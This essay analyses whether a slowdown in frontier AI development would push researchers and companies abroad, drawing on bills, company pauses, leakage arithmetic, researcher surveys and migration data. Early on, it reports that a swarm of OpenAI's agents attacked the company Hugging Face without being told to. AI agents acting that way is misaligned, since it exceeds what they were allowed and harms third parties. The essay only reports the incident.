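# Would a slowdown in AI development drive researchers and companies abroad?

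## What a slowdown restricts, and what could move abroad

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A small number of companies build these models, led as of late 2026 by OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. Developers train each model by processing vast amounts of data on specialised chips in data centres. The computing power this takes is called "compute". Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

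Calls to build these models more slowly go back at least to 2023. They became much louder in 2026, and some now come from the companies themselves. In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought a slowdown made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to.

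The standard objection to a slowdown is that researchers would emigrate, companies would follow, and somebody would build the same model in a country with fewer rules. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the slowdown forbids and which of the things needed to build a frontier model can be moved abroad.

A slowdown is any binding limit that makes frontier AI development slower than it would otherwise be. A pause is a slowdown that stops a defined activity entirely for a time. The restricting country is the one that imposes the limit, and a destination country is any country without one to which people or work might move. An engineer unwilling to wait would have to go abroad if a national law binds every company, whereas she could join a domestic competitor if only her own employer slowed down.

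### What the rules could forbid

A cap on training compute is the easiest limit to specify, because a regulator can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the days they run. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before the US Congress, uses compute to define which systems it covers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ computing operations, which the head of a new federal department would adjust each year. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. The same run would be lawful in a country without the cap, so a compute cap gives a company a reason to train abroad.

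Amodei would rather base the limit on a model's capabilities. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes that regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He suggests no specific thresholds and leaves a qualified agency to set them. A company facing this kind of rule could avoid the restriction by doing the safety work instead of moving abroad.

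A stricter slowdown would stop new training runs altogether. Under the bill's pause, as The Standard describes it, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The pause has no fixed end date. This version of a slowdown probably gives people who train frontier models the most reason to look abroad.

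A slowdown could also target the use of AI to automate AI research. In the extreme case, called full recursive self-improvement, a system builds its more capable successor with no human involvement. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wants an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, with narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. Under such a rule, researchers would keep their jobs, chips and older models, but would have to work on later models without the new one for two or three months. Emigrating would not restore their access, because the new model's weights belong to the employer they would be leaving.

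Delayed release is a borderline case. Companies would keep building models but test finished ones for longer before releasing them. The newsletter ChinaTalk does not consider this pacing because it does not slow the growth of capabilities, which seems mostly right. A long delay reduces revenue, which may slow later development, but it hardly stops researchers from doing research.

The reach of the rule matters as much as its form, because the more places it covers, the fewer people can leave and the worse their choice of destinations. If one US state imposes a limit, a company can escape it by moving to another state, and nobody needs a visa. Amodei wants federal law to be a floor that states may exceed, so such differences could persist under his plan. If the whole country imposes the limit, the destinations include close allies. If a bloc of democracies imposes it, which is the second step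 of Amodei's September plan, most of those destinations disappear, and those left are more likely to be rivals. Only an agreement that also bound China, his third step, would remove the most important of them.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

So far, companies have slowed themselves. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the pause came at a "real competitive cost". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to make its next model more secure and better aligned. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reproduces his post. Anthropic moved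 the start of pretraining from November to January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by then.

The delay is narrower than the headlines suggested, since smaller research projects continue. But Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, limited internal use of one, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using newly trained models to help develop more powerful ones, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

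In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under this proposal, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, it is hard to say whether the proposal would be a binding slowdown.

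OpenAI and Anthropic had both put forward plans for federal law in June. As Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Anthropic's framework would let a government agency block dangerous models, but it covers only developers that train with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Researchers could avoid size limits like these without moving abroad by leaving a large company and founding a small one in the same city, at least until it grew.

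The superintelligence bill is the only proposal in Congress that would plainly impose a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could forfeit intellectual property and assets tied to a violation, and that the bill calls for international agreements to stop anyone building superintelligence outside the United States. Its sponsors have therefore at least considered that development could move abroad. Both versions remain in committee, and Sanders intends to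 revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports.

The Trump administration opposes these measures. Its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard, and Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the same essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI development, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The state laws that Anthropic has backed in California, New York and Illinois require transparency but do not limit the speed of development. As of early December 2026, no US law imposes a slowdown, and no other government appears to have imposed one. Nobody has observed how researchers respond to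 a binding limit, so forecasts have to rely on how they have moved for other reasons.

### Five things that could leave

Frontier AI development needs people, a company to pay them, chips, usually the weights of earlier models, and know-how. Know-how means the methods, lessons from failed experiments, and engineering judgement that researchers carry in their heads. Each of these five moves abroad differently.

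| What moves | How it gets abroad | Can it go without the others? |
|---|---|---|
| People | They emigrate, or work from home for a foreign employer | Yes. Their know-how goes with them; chips and weights stay behind |
| Companies | They change their legal seat or open a foreign subsidiary | On paper, yes. Staff and data centres can stay where they are |
| Chips | Someone ships them, or rents time on chips already abroad | Yes, but they need people who can manage very large training runs |
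| Model weights | Someone copies a file | Yes, and nobody has to travel. The recipient needs chips to run the model |
| Know-how | In people's heads; also through papers, blog posts and talk | In part. Written methods travel alone; judgement mostly does not |

Little of this is useful on its own. A team of excellent researchers cannot train a frontier model without chips. Someone who copies a model's weights can run and adapt that model, but it falls behind as others improve (this is one reason Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters). People can use chips remotely, so a company could keep every employee in its home country and run its training in a foreign data centre. Whether that counts as evasion depends on whether the rule binds the data centre or the company. Enforcing such a rule against a company that changes its nationality is a separate legal problem.

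A good deal of knowledge also leaks without a slowdown. Companies behind the leader can advance more cheaply by learning from its released models, papers, data and staff, which is known as fast-following. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another, and lists the ways Chinese companies do it. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), reuse efficiency gains that others have already proven, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. Spies also steal secrets, and ideas spread through San Francisco house parties. Because all of this already happens, only the additional leakage should count as an effect of a slowdown.

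### The case that a pause backfires

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued in her 2023 essay "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" that a pause would push AI research abroad. She assumed that any realistic pause would leave some countries out, and expected the researchers least concerned with safety to join companies there, some by working remotely from home. Others would continue illegally inside the restricting country, using hardware abroad to avoid detection. Governments outside the pause would use it to attract investment. As their countries caught up, pressure at home to lift the pause would grow, and it might end abruptly, followed by a dangerous burst of progress. During the pause, safety researchers would also lose the feedback they get from working on newer models.

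This argument could hold even if few people left, provided they were key to AI development and could get enough chips abroad. Belrose argued from incentives and did not estimate the number of people or chips, so the strength of the argument depends on evidence about both.

Strictly, regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to another jurisdiction to escape a rule. OpenAI used the phrase for a related worry in its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI action plan. The submission counted regulatory arbitrage among China's advantages, because separate state laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. In that case nobody relocates, and Chinese companies gain because the laws restrict their competitors but not them. Amodei's argument against a pause, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, also doesn't depend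 on anyone moving abroad.

Others argue that frontier work depends too much on its location to move abroad. Alberto says two American companies dominate progress at the frontier, and expects others to struggle to catch them. Their position depends on very large data centres, the electricity to run them, investors willing to pay, and hundreds of colleagues who already know how to work together. A researcher who emigrates leaves all of this behind. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. It concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the worry about China is manageable, because there are other ways to hold China back.

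The two sides may be picturing slowdowns of different lengths. Few people would emigrate over a six-week delay, but a ban with no end date would give them time to sell their houses and move, and other governments time to build data centres. The claim that the work is tied to place therefore gets weaker the longer the ban lasts.

### Measuring what moves

Economists who study climate policy met this problem first. If one country taxes carbon, its steelmakers may lose business to foreign ones that pay no tax. Its lower demand for fuel also pushes down the world price, so that other countries burn more. The name for this is carbon leakage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its 2007 assessment, measured it as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for AI:

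L = progress gained abroad because of the policy ÷ progress forgone at home

Suppose the restricting country would make 12 months' worth of progress in a year without a slowdown, but makes six with one. Developers abroad would make nine months' worth without the slowdown, and make ten with it. The restricting country loses six months of progress and developers abroad gain one, so L = 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. The calculation excludes the other nine months of progress abroad because they would have happened anyway.

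A restricting country's relative position can worsen a lot even when the leakage rate is low. In this example, its lead would have grown by three months over the year without the restriction, but it shrinks by four instead, a difference of seven months. Six of those months come from the country's own restraint and one from leakage, so an L of 17% will not much reassure someone whose main fear is losing the race.

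The ratio also gives a month of progress abroad the same weight as a month at home, which Belrose would dispute. If progress abroad is k times as dangerous per month, the slowdown increases total danger once L exceeds 1/k. If L is 17%, k would have to be above about six for that to happen. Months are also a more ambiguous unit than tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a month gained by a country well behind the frontier may only repeat progress that others have already made.

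L can also be negative. If foreign developers depend on copying the leader, they have less to copy when it slows down, so their own progress slows too. For a pure release delay, L is undefined, because the restricting country forgoes no capability progress and the denominator is zero. ChinaTalk gives an example of such a delay. If drafting behind American companies is worth about six months to Chinese companies, and the American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the Chinese companies lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from.

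## Whether researchers would stop, switch work or leave

How much work a slowdown sends abroad depends first on what people do when it halts their projects. They can stop working on AI, switch to AI work the rules still allow, emigrate and carry on, or carry on illegally at home. Only those who emigrate or secretly work for a foreign employer add to progress abroad. Secretly continuing a domestic project also undermines the slowdown, but it does not count as leakage because the progress happens at home.

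### The four choices

Some people would stop. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, when no law required it, and told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die". Many researchers with similar worries stay in their jobs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal for a joint walkout, suggests they may think that their own work is harmless, that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, or that they can't change anything alone. A binding slowdown would weaken the last reason, since everyone else in the country would have to stop too.

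Switching to permitted work would disrupt a researcher's life much less than stopping or moving abroad, because she would keep her salary, colleagues and house. Anthropic's recent transfers suggest that a company can arrange this quickly. Researchers also seem to think safety research is worthwhile. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 72% of respondents wanted more of it in AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers about the future of their field. That doesn't mean they want to do it themselves. Someone who took her job to build the most capable model in the world may find compliance work dull. Under a compute cap she could keep improving training methods on small models, but a broader ban would leave her fewer interesting alternatives.

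Ambition is probably the main reason to emigrate, along with money if a foreign company offers enough. The drawbacks of moving depend heavily on family. They are serious for someone with children at school and a partner who would have to give up a job, and may be negligible for a foreign national whose parents live in the destination country.

The expected length of the slowdown matters because the cost of moving is mostly fixed, while the benefit grows with every month of frontier work that the move makes possible. Suppose a researcher values each such month at v, moving takes m months, and the move costs her C. If she expects the slowdown to last T months, she gains by leaving only if

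v × (T − m) > C

If a researcher would lose four months of frontier work while moving abroad, and the other drawbacks of moving are as bad for her as losing six more, she should stay unless she expects the slowdown to last more than ten months. A government that announced a three-month pause and extended it three times, by three months each time, would therefore drive out fewer people than one that announced a full-year pause, at least while people believed each new deadline.

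Researchers who will neither stop nor leave home could carry on illegally. Small projects are easier to keep secret, because every extra person who knows about a project might report it. If each member independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, a group of ten has about an 82% chance of staying secret (0.98¹⁰), but a group of 100 has only about a 13% chance. Frontier training takes large teams, so illegal work would probably consist mostly of small experiments or of quietly advising a company abroad. Long prison sentences would deter some people even from that.

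People who believe AI is dangerous would find it easier to comply with a slowdown in any form, and some people have quickly become more convinced of the danger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this community used to expect the worst risks in perhaps a decade and now expects them within a few years, though many of its premises remain hotly contested. The most influential new evidence is a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important data. If a slowdown were based on evidence like this, most of the researchers it stopped would have to trust the case for it without being able to check the key data.

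That could damage the legitimacy of the law, which already has powerful opponents. TechRadar reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the warnings fearmongering. A researcher who agreed with either of them would feel little obligation to obey the law. A researcher who accepted the danger might feel the same way if they thought the law was pointless because other countries would carry on.

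### What researchers say about the pace of AI

More than a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324 a few days later, and it eventually reached 1,386.

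The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that society may need the option to buy time. They ask only that the US government support international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A person could sign and still want development to continue at full speed for now, provided that governments gained the ability to slow it later.

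Signing also carried little risk. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter's aim in statements to CNN. OpenAI even helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the launch-day list on GitHub, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Some work on pretraining, but others are recruiters and salespeople, so the total overstates the number of researchers. We also can't tell from the letter what colleagues who did not sign think.

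The larger problem with using the letter as evidence about leakage is that it concerns a coordinated slowdown. Its signatories say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI adds in his comment that no individual actor is willing to. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to stop together. Someone can consistently prefer a joint slowdown to none, and no slowdown to one in her own country alone. She would sign the letter, but if her country slowed down alone, she might still evade the law or leave because of it.

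She might also stay. Amodei signed despite his fear of a Chinese lead in AI. Researchers who agree with him may resent a unilateral slowdown because it helps China, and may refuse to work there for the same reason. They would presumably have fewer qualms about working in a friendly democracy.

AI Impacts surveys a much broader group. Its newest survey dates from December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full wording of the question from the previous edition, including the instruction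 to "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally".

| Preferred rate of progress | December 2024 | October 2023 (675 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 9% | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | about 25% | 30% |
| Current speed | 29% | 27% |
| Faster | 34% | 38% |

Opinion was evenly divided in both years. The share that wanted much slower progress nearly doubled, but the share that wanted somewhat slower progress shrank, so the two together stayed at about a third. The question assumes that any change in pace affects all projects equally, so no country could gain work from another that slowed down. A respondent who chose "much slower" may well oppose a slowdown in one country alone.

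Unlike the letter, these surveys reach people who did not volunteer an opinion, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups responded to the 2023 edition at similar rates. The departure of staff at frontier companies would matter most, but Portfolio notes that they are probably under-represented, because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

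The December 2024 answers also predate the events of 2026, and newer polls are much smaller. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, sampling error alone is nearly ten percentage points either way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If this is the same survey, the additional respondents would be those who want development stopped altogether.

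### A pledge to stop together

Even if we know that a researcher wants slower progress, we know little about what they would give up for it. The first step in the walkout proposal is to find this out by surveying employees at frontier companies on whether they would sign any version of a conditional pledge and, if not, what prevents them.

The pledge would be roughly that each signatory will stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier company sign. Signatories could take holiday or unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would verify where each person worked and keep the names secret until enough people had signed. In the meantime, it would publish a running total for each company, without naming the company, so that signatories could prepare as the threshold approached.

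The proposal addresses the feeling of powerlessness, since nobody has to act until many others have promised to act too. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff used the same logic in a 2026 open letter against looser limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they wrote that the government's pressure on the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The proposal also takes inspiration from synthetic biologists who voluntarily halted work they had pioneered towards mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules, although they had far less to lose because nobody was making billions from mirror bacteria.

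One weak point is that the threshold must be met at each company separately, so the least willing workforce can block the whole proposal. The proposal lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. At its launch, *Pacing the Frontier* had only 18 signatories from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and several of those worked at Thinking Machines, Microsoft or Amazon. Even with N set at only 20, that letter would have failed at xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, though it required no sacrifice. Dropping the Chinese companies would make the threshold easier to reach, but American staff might not sign if their Chinese competitors could keep working.

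No one can enforce the promise, either. Once the names are public, a signatory who keeps working while her rivals walk out risks her reputation but may gain a promotion. Those who walk out could lose their jobs. According to the proposal, people on H-1B visas, the usual US visa for skilled workers, would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Some would have to leave the country, so a walkout meant to slow AI could itself cause emigration. The website would also need to check work email addresses without alerting employers, and the proposal concedes that every way of doing this carries some risk.

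A commenter on the proposal doubts that researchers have enough leverage, because capabilities may depend more on chips and data than on people. In that case, a walkout would slow progress only a little. He also estimates that the companies he trusts least are two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need their staff to join too. According to the reply, researchers' window for a major impact may indeed be closing. If progress depends less on individual researchers, it also matters less whether they move abroad.

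### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

AI researchers have shown that they can act together at short notice. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, Microsoft announced that it would hire him to lead a new AI research group. Within about a day, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman. Altman was reinstated within days, so the employees did not have to carry out their threat.

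The episode suggests that a slowdown could lead whole teams to leave suddenly, and that counting individual preferences might not predict this. A researcher who would never emigrate alone may go if her manager and closest colleagues are going. Loyalty can also keep a team at home, because if its leaders accept the slowdown, most of the others probably will too. In 2023, OpenAI employees also had a financial reason to do what loyalty favoured, because they owned valuable shares in the company and expected to sell some of them soon.

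But the threat was unusually easy to make. Microsoft is an American company and had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so nobody needed to apply for a foreign visa or learn a new language. It also ran the data centres on which OpenAI trained its models and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the team would have kept its compute. Researchers fleeing a national slowdown would have to leave their country and could easily lose access to compute. We also know only how many people signed the letter, not how many would have left, and some may have signed because they expected the board to give in.

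### If the least worried leave first

Which researchers leave may matter as much as how many do. Belrose expected those least concerned about safety to go first, which seems plausible, since people who think the danger is tiny have less reason to accept a slowdown. Researchers disagree enough about the danger for this to make a difference. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The median was 10%.

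Suppose the restricting country has 2,000 frontier researchers. As in the survey, half are "worried", meaning they put the risk at 10% or more, and half are "unworried". Companies in the destination country have 200 researchers, split the same way. Suppose also that 9% of the unworried researchers (90 people) emigrate from the restricting country, but only 1% of the worried ones (10 people).

| | Before | After |
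|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the restricting country | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Share who are unworried | 50% | 48% |
| Researchers in the destination country | 200 | 300 |
| Share who are unworried | 50% | 63% |

Only 5% of the workforce has left, so the overall outlook of researchers in the restricting country has barely changed. In the destination country, the unworried share has risen by 13 percentage points. If all 100 emigrants joined one company with 50 researchers, its unworried share would rise from 50% to 77%. If the same number had left at random, the unworried share would have stayed at 50% everywhere.

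The result depends on the ninefold difference in emigration rates, which is made up. The more that family ties, nationality and job offers decide who leaves, the more the emigrants' views on extinction will resemble those of researchers overall, because these factors have little to do with such views. The share of worried researchers, half in the survey, may also be higher or lower at frontier companies.

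Researchers who think the risk from AI is low may still care about safety. Some may think so because they expect safety research to succeed, and they would want to continue that research abroad. In an established foreign company, managers and regulators decide how much testing a model gets, and a newly arrived engineer has little say. If the researchers who leave are less worried about risk than those who stay, the difference would matter more in a company they founded themselves, because they would write its safety rules.

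## How often AI researchers have actually moved between countries

Many AI researchers say they might move abroad, but far fewer do, so forecasts of departures based on survey answers will probably be too high.

### What researchers said in 2019

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed AI researchers about where they might move and why. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed it. It ran in September and October 2019, before the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT. Respondents lived in 27 countries, with 209 in the United States. They were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, so the sample underrepresents company researchers, whom a slowdown would affect most.

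Survey respondents named the countries they had "a greater than 25% likelihood of moving to for work or study" within three years. Of those living outside the United States, 58% named it. The United Kingdom came next with 35%, then Canada (28%), Switzerland (25%) and France (16%). Fewer people than this planned to move, since someone who puts her chance of moving at 30% will probably stay. Still, only 37% of US residents named no country, the highest share anywhere. In China, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the share was between 14% and 17%.

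Respondents could tick as many reasons for moving as they liked. Good professional opportunities mattered to 91%, lifestyle and culture to 79%, the destination's political climate to 66%, friends, family or other personal ties there to 60%, and easy immigration or incentives to come to 47%. A slowdown would directly reduce professional opportunities at home, but it would not create any abroad. A country can also have excellent research without attracting many people. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of the journal *Nature*, in which more than 60% expected China to have the best physical and biological science by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there.

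Respondents in English-speaking countries were the most likely to see visas as a problem for AI research. In the United States, 69% said that visa and immigration problems for foreign researchers and students seriously hindered high-quality AI research, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom, 29% in Canada, and 10% to 18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France. Across the whole sample, 24% said that immigration difficulties where they lived would matter in a decision to move, but that figure includes citizens, who have no such difficulties. Among US residents who had taken their first degree abroad, and so were probably not citizens, the figure was 40%.

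Many foreign researchers in the United States therefore had a reason to leave long before anyone proposed a slowdown, although visas seem to matter less than jobs and family. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite another survey, of people with AI doctorates from US universities. Among those who had left the country, 58% called job opportunities highly relevant to their decision, 57% said the same of family and friends, and 33% said it of the US immigration system.

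### What 100 researchers did over the next six years

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started from an existing sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 were working or studying at US institutions in 2019 and had taken their first degree in China, which served as a stand-in for nationality. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

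The departures work out at about 2.3% per year. Because the sample is only 100 people, the true share that left over the six years could plausibly be between 8% and 21%, but even at 21%, nearly four in five stayed. The share that left is also close to the historical pattern, since about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate used to stay long term.

The result is more striking because these researchers had many reasons to leave. US officials discussed banning all Chinese students, visa renewals took months, and prosecutors charged Chinese researchers in prominent cases, many of which later failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Over the same years, Chinese companies began to train frontier models, so researchers could go home and still work at the forefront of the field. However,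 pandemic travel restrictions made moving in either direction harder.

Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed a similar population in 2019, so their respondents' expectations can be roughly compared with the moves in the Carnegie sample. Among respondents with a first degree from China, 53% saw a greater than 25% chance of moving to China within three years. Even if each of them had put the chance at only 25%, about 13% of the group should have moved by 2022. In the Carnegie sample, 10% had moved by 2025, after twice as long. The two groups are small and do not match exactly, since the survey also covered people living outside the United States. Still, the researchers who named China probably overestimated their chances of going.

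The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models.

Sheehan and Zhuang caution that their data cover only people who were already in the United States, and that there are signs a growing share of talented Chinese researchers never come.

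### Fewer people arriving

Newer data support that caveat. In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. It found that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. "Top" here means having a paper at NeurIPS. The sample covers the 10,280 of 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference whose education Ma and Yang could trace in full.

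The details suggest that this large shift does not reflect researchers leaving the United States in great numbers. *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, a report on the study in the South Korean newspaper 세계일보, gives enough figures to work out where people in the 2025 sample started and where they ended up.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Took first degree there and work there | 1,214 | 4,056 |
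| Took first degree there but work elsewhere | 155 | 1,847 |
| Took first degree elsewhere but work there | 2,300 | 118 |
| Total working there | 3,514 | 4,174 |

These totals cover whole careers, so they do not show how many people moved in 2025. The main change since 2022 is that more Chinese graduates now stay in China. The share working there rose from 57% to 69%, while the share working in the United States fell from 32% to 21%. Chinese graduates also make up a much larger part of the whole sample than in 2022. In an interview reported in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), Ma pointed out that their share of researchers working in the United States still rose by four percentage points. The United States has kept attracting Chinese researchers, but the number who stay in China has grown much faster.

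The table also suggests that researchers who took their first degree abroad might be more likely to leave the United States during a slowdown than those who took it there. They make up about 65% of researchers in the country. They have probably moved abroad at least once, and many could return to a country where they are citizens. Only 11% of people with an American first degree work abroad.

China would probably attract few researchers who took their first degree elsewhere. Of the 4,377 such people in the sample, only 118 (under 3%) work in China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. The imbalance exists even though China has courted foreign scientists for two years with grants and a new visa. Unless a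 slowdown changed researchers' preferences, nearly all those who moved to China because of it would be Chinese by origin.

Other counts suggest that returning to China has become more common. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reports that *The Economist* analysed more than 4,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and found that the share of Chinese researchers returning from abroad had risen from 12% in 2019 to 28%. This seems to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of ten in 100. The figures probably differ because *The Economist* included people who went home straight after a foreign degree, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group that excluded anyone who had already gone home by 2019. If so, people are most likely to return before they settle into a job, and established employees of American AI companies would be harder to move than new graduates.

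Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* measures net flow, the number of AI authors and inventors moving to a country minus the number leaving. For the United States, the 12-month rolling average of net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, as the label suggests, the country gained about 3,900 people a year at the peak and about 300 a year in 2025. The same data put the number of AI authors and inventors in the United States at about 220,000, so even the peak annual gain was under 2% of the total.

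According to the report's summary, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. The section on mobility gives only net flow, so this figure is easy to misread. A net gain of 26 could mean 126 arrivals and 100 departures, or 1,026 arrivals and 1,000 departures, and the second case would be much more worrying to anyone who fears an exodus. The data also exclude people working in China, so they may omit the moves most relevant to this question.

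### About thirty returnees in a year

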